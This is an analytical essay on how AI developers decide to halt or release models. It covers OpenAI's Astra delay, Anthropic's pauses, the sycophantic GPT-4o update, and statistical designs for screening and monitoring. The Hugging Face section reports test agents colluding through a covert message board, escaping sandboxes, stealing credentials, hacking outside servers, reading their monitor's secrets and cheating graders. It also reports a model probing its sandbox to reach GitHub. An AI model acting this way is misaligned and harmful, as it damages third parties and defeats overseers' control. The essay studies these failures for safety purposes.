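OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. When OpenAI announced the finding, a White House official confirmed that the company had told the government it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The original launch date was unclear, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the delay was. Even if Astra had been ready to launch on 7 August, the delay would have been only 27 days.

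There are two reasons to doubt that the finding delayed the release much. By OpenAI's account, some of the improvements that made Astra safe enough to release came from long-running projects that included changes to its pretraining. OpenAI could not have made those changes in August. OpenAI also announced that Astra was Critical on the same day it announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient, so the public never saw a confirmed Critical finding hold the model back.

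Still, the finding led staff to stop work they would otherwise have continued, move it to more secure systems and extend their monitoring. Whether it also changed the launch depends on which safeguards Astra would have had without it. If OpenAI already planned to use all the same safeguards, the halt was a short delay before a planned launch. If the finding led to stronger safeguards, it worked much as an if-then policy should, even if the launch date hardly changed.

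It is harder to say whether the halt prevented harm, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released Astra in August as it was. Astra's results on the honeypot test suggest it was less likely than Sol to attack something on its own initiative. But it was much more capable, and criminals might have been able to misuse it under weaker safeguards.

### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws to slow AI development and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. These included three separate delays:

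- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because it found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.
- It limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

Several news reports did not clearly separate Anthropic's pause on releasing models from its delay in training the next one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it, but the six weeks applied to the training of the next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the same step both as a paused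 release and as postponed training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) mentioned only the paused releases in its headline and summary. A reader of all three could easily conclude that a dangerous test result had stopped Anthropic from training its next model.

Only the release pause followed from a stated finding, which was about safeguards. Amodei wrote that the classifiers fell short of "the standard that we believe more capable models require". This finding may have been correct even if the models were no more capable than Anthropic expected. The statement that Johnson quotes includes no score, so outsiders can't tell by how much the classifiers fell short. A finding may also have led Anthropic to limit internal use, but Amodei cited only continued testing and stronger controls.

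Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the precautionary training delay gave Anthropic more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would give up almost half of a three-month lead over a rival. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

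Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The company had been publicly traded for only eleven days, and a share price can move for many reasons on a single day, but the rise is some evidence that investors don't always punish a delay.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. The wait applies whatever the tests find, so it isn't a halt in the sense used here. It helps detect hazards mainly by giving testers time to find a reason for a real halt.

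A few days after the essay, it was too early to say whether the release pause was a response to a real danger or a false alarm. Anthropic could provide better evidence by letting outside attackers test both the old classifiers and the improved ones. If the attackers could easily bypass the old classifiers to get dangerous help, but not the new ones, the case for the pause would be much stronger.

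### The GPT-4o update

Hazards have also reached users despite developers' own warnings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, though people often describe their comments as a warning about flattery. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test seemed to like it.

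OpenAI had no rule for how to act on the testers' unease. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for false statements and deception were used mainly to track progress. There was no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

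The comparison test was poor evidence because users tend to like flattery. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates but only 15% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31%. Now suppose that users prefer 70% of sound updates to the old version, but 80% of sycophantic ones. If the fault the testers suspect is sycophancy, a good result in the comparison test should raise the probability of a fault slightly further, to 34%. OpenAI treated the users' approval as a reason to launch, but it should have barely changed the estimate.

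Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and user tests overrule the testers' judgment. That criticism is fair for this launch, but a general rule of halting whenever an expert feels uneasy could produce many false alarms if experts often feel uneasy about sound updates. A better response would have been to delay the launch briefly and find out what was bothering the testers.

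ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a small change in the model's behaviour could affect many people. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Because OpenAI could reverse the release so quickly, missing the problem did much less harm than it would have if the model's weights had been published. But some users were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and restoring the old model could not undo what they had done because of that advice.

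OpenAI later found several likely causes. It had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but combining them may have caused the problem, so a company could test every change separately and still miss the harm.

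The company then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and user tests looked good. Findings of this kind previously had no threshold for blocking a launch.

OpenAI regarded the launch as a miss. It is unknown whether the launch met the definition of a miss in safety policies, because nobody has shown that the update caused severe harm during the few days it was in use.

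### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from models that OpenAI was testing, mainly a research prototype that it never intended to release. A rule that applied only at launch would not have stopped the attack.

Signs of trouble appeared two months earlier. OpenAI trained and tested these models as agents in *sandboxes* (isolated virtual computers), where they could download software through a shared storage service called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes.

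On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move around the network. OpenAI's technical report states that the on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

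The staff investigated the alert and correctly identified its cause, so this doesn't look like alarm fatigue. But they underestimated what the alert meant. The activity may have seemed less strange because models in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

OpenAI had no published threshold for stopping an evaluation, and it was not using its best monitors on this one. Those monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI had concentrated them on internal use of its frontier models and on its main reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In effect, it had underestimated what a model could do from inside a test. It had also switched off some safeguards for ExploitGym to measure the models' full abilities. Such measurement requires this, but it also means that a model is most dangerous during testing.

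OpenAI did halt the tests once. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board.

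Over the next few days, agents found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that people had accidentally made public. They combined these with flaws in the company's systems to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into other services and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them.

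OpenAI was slow to realise that it was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind the attack only on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity on its internal systems.

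OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but the harm to other companies, the investigation and the weeks of interrupted research must have far outweighed the disruption of stopping one test in June. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### What investigators learned later

OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used its review of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. They will probably do better on this incident than on the next one, which may look quite different.

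The review also found that agents' message board discussions were mostly about tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, a pattern that staff could have looked for in advance. There were 198 such tasks, some of which may have been impossible. They made up 22% of the 898 ExploitGym tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed. Agents that could not solve a task honestly kept trying, and some moved on to riskier methods. Limiting how long agents could work on these tasks might have prevented much of the trouble, with little effect on the test.

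Training had made matters worse by sometimes rewarding this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software used a security flaw to copy the original instead, and received a high reward. The attack on Hugging Face didn't earn the agents a better score. Most had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers.

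Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of only six days at OpenAI, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. More people watching the test might therefore have caught the agents sooner.

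OpenAI has since written clearer rules for who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't dismiss the most serious alerts within 30 minutes. The law may still have a gap because, as The Next Web points out, the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the prototype never reached the market.

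### Hits, misses and unknowns

The harm to Hugging Face was far less severe than the harm safety policies are meant to prevent. The two decisions in this case are therefore judged in the table by a lower standard, which is whether stopping the test would have prevented enough harm to be justified.

| Case | Decision | Outcome | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Release with added protections | Hit or false alarm | Unknown whether the model would have caused severe harm without them |
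| Astra, August 2026 | Pause some work and delay release | Hit or false alarm | Unknown; the length of the delay is also unclear |
| Astra, 3 September 2026 | Release with safeguards and restricted access | Correct pass or miss | Unknown; harm could still come to light |
| Anthropic's paused releases, announced November 2026 | Hold back models until classifiers improve | Hit or false alarm | Unknown, and too recent to judge |
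| Anthropic's limits on internal use, announced November 2026 | Restrict staff access | Not classified | Anthropic gave no finding as the reason |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Postpone pretraining | Not classified | No finding caused it |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Release despite testers' unease | Miss by OpenAI's own standard | The behaviour was harmful; severe harm is unproven |
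| Hugging Face incident, 27 June 2026 | Continue the test | Miss | Agents went on to attack other companies |
| Hugging Face incident, 5 to 7 July 2026 | Stop the tests, then restart them | Hit, then a miss | The hazard was still there when the tests resumed |

The two-day halt in July is the only one in the table that we can confidently call justified, and we can do so only because OpenAI ended it too soon.

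## Should one result decide, or should the response come in stages?

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had to decide from a single alert whether to stop the hacking test, and they let it run. In August, after the first worrying results on Astra, the company paused some work, collected better evidence and decided 25 days later. The formulas so far assume that a developer has one result and must either halt or release. A developer can often do better by gathering more evidence before deciding, or by choosing a response between those two.

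### A cheap screen followed by a stronger test

In the worked case (10% of models hazardous, misses 20 times as bad as false alarms, d′ = 1.5), the test flags 462 of 1,000 models at its best cutoff of 0.22, and only 90 of those are hazardous. If the developer uses this test as a screen, it can hold the 462 models and give them an independent follow-up test with a d′ of 2, such as a study with experts. Among the held models, 19% are hazardous instead of 10%, so the formula gives a follow-up cutoff of 0.21.

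Together, the two tests catch 87% of hazardous models and stop 17% of safe ones. Of the final halts, 36% are justified, compared with 19% when the screen is used alone. As with OpenAI's deep dives, the second test reduces false alarms but clears a few hazardous models that the screen had caught.

| Design | Stronger tests per 1,000 models | Hits | False alarms | Share of halts that are justified | Expected cost per model |
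|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 0 | 90% | 41% | 19% | 0.57F |
| Stronger test alone | 1,000 | 92% | 27% | 27% | 0.41F |
| Screen at 0.22, then stronger test | 462 | 87% | 17% | 36% | 0.42F |
| Screen at −0.5, then stronger test | 720 | 92% | 23% | 31% | 0.37F |
| Both tests on every model, scores combined | 1,000 | 94% | 18% | 37% | 0.27F |

Giving every model the stronger test would lead to about the same expected loss from errors as screening first with a cutoff of 0.22. The screen's main benefit is that 538 models never need weeks of expert time. Lowering the cutoff to −0.5 reduces the expected loss to 0.37F, but 258 more models then need the stronger test.

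The approach in the last row does best because it uses all the evidence. If the two tests are independent, their combined sensitivity is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. A developer should keep using the screening score after the follow-up result arrives, because a model that barely failed both tests is less worrying than one that failed both badly.

The first hold has to cause a smaller loss than a full halt, because more than 200 of the 1,000 models are safe ones that the developer holds and then clears. If a hold caused the same loss as a full halt, the total would be 0.64F, and the developer would do better to use the screen alone. The staged design is better only if a hold causes less than about 70% of the loss from a full halt, before counting the extra tests. If a full halt means a six-week delay, the follow-up has to take about four weeks or less. OpenAI's follow-up on Astra took 25 days, so it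 would have met that limit. A hold also needs to contain the danger, and it won't if staff carry on using the model as before.

### When both tests have the same blind spot

These figures depend heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose half of the safe models that fail the screen do so for a reason that also makes them fail the follow-up, such as having memorised the answers to both. The false-alarm rate would then be 29% instead of 17%, and only 25% of halts would be justified.

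Both tests can also miss the same hazardous model, if testers elicit its abilities poorly each time or the model recognises that it is being tested. Running both tests on every model would then help much less. If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their combined d′ is only 2.08, barely better than the stronger test alone.

The follow-up should therefore be a different kind of test. In July 2026, OpenAI described failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared only when its own staff used the model. In one case, the model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could upload code to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier, less persistent models had given up. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

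In a LessWrong post, Joey KL proposes making gradual release a regular stage, as an additional source of assurance, because leading models have become much better at recognising tests. Real use is hard to fake and would catch some problems that no designed test would. But a gradual release can also cause real harm, so it suits cases where the harm would start small and the developer could reverse it. It would be unsuitable for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

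### Screening in practice

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. It starts with low-cost evaluations and "pre-hazard" thresholds, and has separate thresholds for hazardous capabilities. This is sensible for a small developer, because an expert study of a model that fails even the easy tests would waste money.

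Companies also screen the activity of models already in use. In 2024, Anthropic outlined a system in which a small model would scan conversations using little compute and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers. Probes of the model's internal activity come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond.

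Extra layers can greatly reduce alarm fatigue. The monitor in the earlier example produced about 1,010 flags a day, only nine or ten of them correct. If another layer kept 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the others, people would see about 59 flags a day, nine of them correct. One person could review those in five hours, whereas reviewing all 1,010 would take ten or eleven people working full-time. But each layer also misses some real problems. If each of four layers passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, only 81% reach a person.

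### Warning lines below the danger line

A developer can also set an early warning below the critical level of ability, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. Google released the model and sped up its work on protections.

The gap between the two lines is a *safety buffer*, which has to cover errors in the test and any progress models make before the next test. Suppose danger begins at 70 points on some scale, models gain 3 points a month, and the developer tests every three months. Models could then gain 9 points between tests. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, another 8 points would cover it 95% of the time. The alert threshold should therefore be 70 − 9 − 8 = 53. If the developer tested every six months, the threshold should be 44.

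In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently predict its sixfold scaling buffer. It said this posed little risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that numerical predictions might become necessary later. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't have to rush them. A longer interval requires a larger allowance for progress, although better tests justify a smaller one for error.

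Uncertainty about how fast models will improve can make a buffer impractically wide. If models in the example might gain as much as 8 points a month, a six-month buffer would put the alert threshold at 14, and nearly every model would exceed it. The developer would do better to test more often and use a shorter buffer, or to keep the wide buffer and respond to the alert with a small step, such as starting work on safeguards.

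*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) uses two lines for seven kinds of risk. Models below the *yellow line* are in a green zone, which allows routine release with continued monitoring. Models between the two lines need stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model is above the *red line*, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is reduced.

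The laboratory applied these lines to 18 models available by July 2025, and none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. A few reasoning models crossed it for deception or for copying themselves, and most models crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

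A line that most models cross does little to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The prescribed response may also come too late. The weights of 13 of the 18 models were public, so some models in the yellow zone for persuasion must have been available to anyone and could not be put under a controlled release. The red line is an unacceptable outcome and the yellow line is a scenario that could contribute to one, so a model in the yellow zone could be close to the red line or far below it.

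### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

Most alarms are either on or off, but a *likelihood alarm* also indicates how probable the danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and people used the information in their decisions without necessarily finding the work more demanding.

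Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with on-off alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. People trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more often and did better at both of their tasks. They were more accurate with either kind of alarm when they could check the underlying data, but checking hurt their other work only with on-off alarms. These were short laboratory tasks with frequent alarms, so the results apply more to staff who review automated flags than to executives deciding on a launch. The executives' decision is somewhat closer to the one faced by LeClerc and Joslyn's students, who made better choices about salting roads when they knew the chance of freezing.

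In the worked case, a developer could call scores between 0.22 and 1.3 amber and higher scores red. About 10% of amber models and 40% of red ones would be hazardous. Both figures are above 4.8%, so a developer that can only halt or release should halt both groups, and the colours would not affect its decision. They become useful when the developer has a milder response than halting.

Suppose that restricting a model to vetted customers prevents 90% of the harm from a hazardous model and costs a fifth as much as halting a safe one. Restriction is better than full release when

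0.9 × h × 20F > (1 − h) × 0.2F,

which means when h, the probability that the model is hazardous, is above 1.1%. Halting is better than restriction only when h is above 29%. The developer should therefore restrict amber models and halt red ones with 40% odds of being hazardous, though the best boundaries for this case are scores of −0.79 and 1.60.

With those boundaries, the expected cost per model falls from 0.57F to 0.31F. That is lower than for most of the two-test designs in the table, even though the developer uses only the weaker test. The developer would give most models, including 73% of safe ones, a restricted release and would halt only 5% of safe models.

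The result depends on how well the restriction works. If it prevented only half of the harm, the developer should use it only when h is between 2% and 7.4%. The expected cost would then be 0.53F, barely lower than without the restriction. A developer that plans to respond in stages should therefore test its restrictions as thoroughly as its models.

### Pausing unless someone shows the alarm is false

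In many organisations, work continues when staff can't tell whether an alarm is real. OpenAI reversed this default in August 2026 for its live monitoring. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. Fortune (2026) described the rule more strongly, as a requirement to pause immediately.

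The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. The rule does not govern whether OpenAI releases a model.

When a pause does little harm, it is reasonable to require conclusive proof that a flag is false before letting a run continue. If pausing a training run for an afternoon does a thousandth as much harm as letting an attack continue, staff should pause unless they are more than 99.9% sure that the flag is false. Few people could be that sure about a complicated system after half an hour.

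The rule might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Staff could not have shown the 27 June alert to be false, because agents were in fact moving around the network. But OpenAI would first have had to extend its best monitors to that test, and those monitors would have had to give the alert top priority.

An agent can also do a lot of damage in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem, so the activity could continue for an hour before staff paused it. The model that escaped its sandbox to reach GitHub needed about that long to find the flaw.

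For some alarms, it is better to stop first and investigate afterwards. In November, OpenAI said that it trains models without an internet connection and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order research systems to stop a model's output, which takes at most 35 seconds. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported both measures. A single detection of internet access should be enough to stop training, because a safe run has no reason to go online and stopping it does little harm.

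A developer could use a similar default for releases. A result above an alert threshold would hold the launch for, say, two weeks, and longer if testers still hadn't explained the result. Such a rule might have changed what happened with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched before anyone had explained the testers' unease. The opposite default, in which a launch goes ahead unless testers prove danger by a deadline, would reward people for stalling the testers.

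### Fixed waiting periods

Other proposals would make a developer wait regardless of what its tests find. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before they use it for AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already called for earlier testing, partly because thieves could steal a model's weights even if nobody was using the model.

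annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a legal waiting period might operate. The developer sends an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of days after that, its staff may use that version only for safety testing. The period would begin at 10 days and might increase to 90, because problems involving long tasks, memory or groups of agents take longer to appear. A new model family would be covered once any version of it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

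Under this proposal, the developer could continue training during the wait. The drawback is that the model may have changed considerably by the time testers understand the version they were given. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing.

Evaluators often need longer than Anthropic's two-week wait. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation.

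A wait delays every model, including the safe ones, so it is justified only if it improves the tests enough to make up for the delay. If testers just repeat tests they have already run, even a one-day wait is too long. In the worked case, raising d′ from 1.5 to 2 saves 0.16F per model. If a false alarm means a six-week delay, the saving is about seven days. Raising d′ to 3 would save about 16 days. Waiting before internal use probably does less harm per day than delaying a launch, because researchers can keep using the previous model, so a longer wait could be justified there.

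Some supporters also want waiting periods to slow AI progress, but the delay may be modest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to test the proposal. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. They expected such short delays because companies would continue their research with models that were only slightly worse.

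*Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delays to public release unless development and internal use are delayed as well. If only public release were delayed, a company could use the model to build its next one while few outsiders were able to examine it.

### Repeated looks at the data

Developers usually test a model more than once. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies that typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. Medical researchers have long known that checking data repeatedly can mislead them, and they have rules for handling this problem.

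Suppose a drug does nothing. A researcher who analyses the results once, at the usual 5% significance level, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has an effect. If the researcher analyses the data five times as they come in, and stops the trial at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, because random variation can produce a significant result at any of the five analyses.

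*A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (O'Brien and Fleming, 1979) proposed a solution that is still common. It requires very strong evidence early in a trial and only slightly more than usual at the end. With five evenly spaced looks at the data, the difference between the groups at look k must exceed 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

| Look | Share of the data available | Standard errors required | Equivalent p-value |
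|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

These boundaries keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. The last boundary is close to the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors, so researchers lose little statistical power by looking early.

In many large trials, an independent *data monitoring committee* reviews the results for each group while the trial is running. The company and the doctors treating patients usually don't see these results, so they can't stop the trial when it suits them. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. It recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer abandoned the drug. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm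 than for benefit, because continuing a harmful trial is the worse mistake.

### Retesting a model until it passes

Checking evaluation results repeatedly makes it too easy for a developer that wants to launch to conclude that its model is safe, just as repeated checks in a drug trial make it too easy to conclude that the drug works.

In the worked case, a hazardous model has a 10% chance of passing the test. If the developer can repeat the test up to five times with fresh questions and accept the first pass, that chance rises to 41%. Hardly any safe models would fail all five times, but the expected loss per model would still rise from 0.57F to 0.83F, which is nearly as high as if every model were halted without testing.

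The developer could correct for this by choosing the number of attempts in advance and making each one harder to pass. With a cutoff of −0.54 on each of five attempts, a hazardous model's overall chance of passing would return to 10%, and the developer would halt 17% of safe models, compared with 41% for a single test. Averaging all five scores would work better, halting 97% of hazardous models and 8% of safe ones. Retesting is therefore useful if the developer counts every result. These figures assume that each attempt has independent errors, so they don't apply if the same weak elicitation affects all five.

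Developers often change the model between attempts. A plan on Anthropic's alignment science blog sets out an explicit procedure for this. If testers find signs of misalignment, the company tries to identify the cause, goes back to an earlier point in training and tries again. It repeats this until the model appears to be well aligned. If attempts keep failing in consistent ways, it changes its plans.

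That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a retraining method either fixes the problem half the time or never does, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The test passes every fixed model and catches 90% of the others. If a model passes after the first round of retraining, there is a 77% chance that it is fixed. If four rounds fail and the fifth passes, the chance is only 23%, because the failures suggest that the method doesn't work and that the pass was luck. Someone who sees only the final result would think the two models equally safe, so a developer should report how many attempts it made.

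## Who should decide, and will the cutoff hold under pressure?

A developer can count every test result and still release a hazardous model if it moves the cutoff after seeing the score. By then it has spent a lot of money on training and customers may be waiting, so it welcomes any reason to think the test was too strict. Even honest people can end up moving the cutoff if they look harder for flaws in bad results than in good ones, as Anthropic did when it followed up only with the staff who had given alarming answers about Opus 4.6.

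Fixing the cutoff in advance guards against this. People have less reason to choose a cutoff that favors a launch when they don't yet know which model it will stop. If the cutoff is published, outsiders can also see when a company has crossed or changed it.

### The Challenger launch

The best-known study of how a safety standard weakens is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The morning was unusually cold, and the rubber O-rings in a booster rocket joint did not seal properly, which let hot gas escape.

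The shuttle's designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. When engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981, they ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose even more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. Later damage was sometimes worse, but each time they could explain it, and it only slightly exceeded what they had already accepted. The standard shifted from no damage to some damage without anyone deciding to change it. Vaughan calls this *normalization of deviance*, and rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

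Each safe landing seemed to support the new standard but was only weak evidence for it. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, seven of the 24 earlier flights had heat damage to their O-rings. If each of those seven had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, there was still a 70% chance that all seven would land safely.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. The engineers could not cite an agreed temperature limit for the booster joints, and a NASA manager objected that they were inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show it was safe.

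The evidence available that night was stronger than anyone realised. The commission found O-ring damage on all three launches below 61°F, but on only 4 of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, a pattern that strong would occur less than 2% of the time. The people in the discussion missed it because they had compared only the flights with damage.

But NASA did have one written rule, a formal constraint it had placed on launches in mid-1985 because of O-ring damage. The manager in charge of the boosters could waive it, and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Vaughan argues that the waivers followed NASA's procedures and had engineering analysis behind them. A cutoff therefore gives little protection if the person it binds can waive it without telling anyone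 more senior.

Something similar happened before the Hugging Face incident, when the agents' early misbehaviour did no visible harm and OpenAI's hacking tests went on.

### When an early rule is wrong

The usual reply is that people write early rules before they understand the danger. Anthropic, for example, has already relaxed its early rule on models that can copy themselves and admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

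A rule can also leave out the danger that matters. GovAI notes that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed all mention of cyber operations, which it had listed as an ability it would keep assessing. Six weeks later, it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. If Anthropic had held models back only when its thresholds required it, it would have released Mythos to everyone.

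This example supports discretion to halt a model, which a fixed cutoff doesn't take away. A company can promise never to release a model that crosses the cutoff and still hold back other models for reasons it didn't foresee. The dispute is about whether the company should have discretion to release a model that has crossed the cutoff.

A rigid rule can also discourage a company from finding out how risky its model is. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, which could mislead the public about the risk.

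Companies should be able to correct a bad rule, but the timing of a correction matters. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic explained that dangerous users were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have accepted it if no launch had been approaching.

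A company could avoid that suspicion by applying the old rule to any model it has already begun to test, unless someone with no stake in the launch approves the new one. It could then fix mistakes in its rules without favouring a particular model.

### Anthropic's argument against binding itself alone

Anthropic's main reason for weakening its commitment to pause was competition. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses to add protections while others carry on without them, Anthropic says, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concludes that it cannot commit to the necessary protections unless others adopt them too. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

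The first premise is true, but total risk also includes the company's own share. If one company pauses alone, total risk rises only if its rivals add more risk in response than the pause removes. Suppose one company adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals together add 4 (invented figures). If it pauses for a year and its rivals become 10% riskier, the total falls from 5 points to 4.4. The total would rise only if the rivals became more than 25% riskier.

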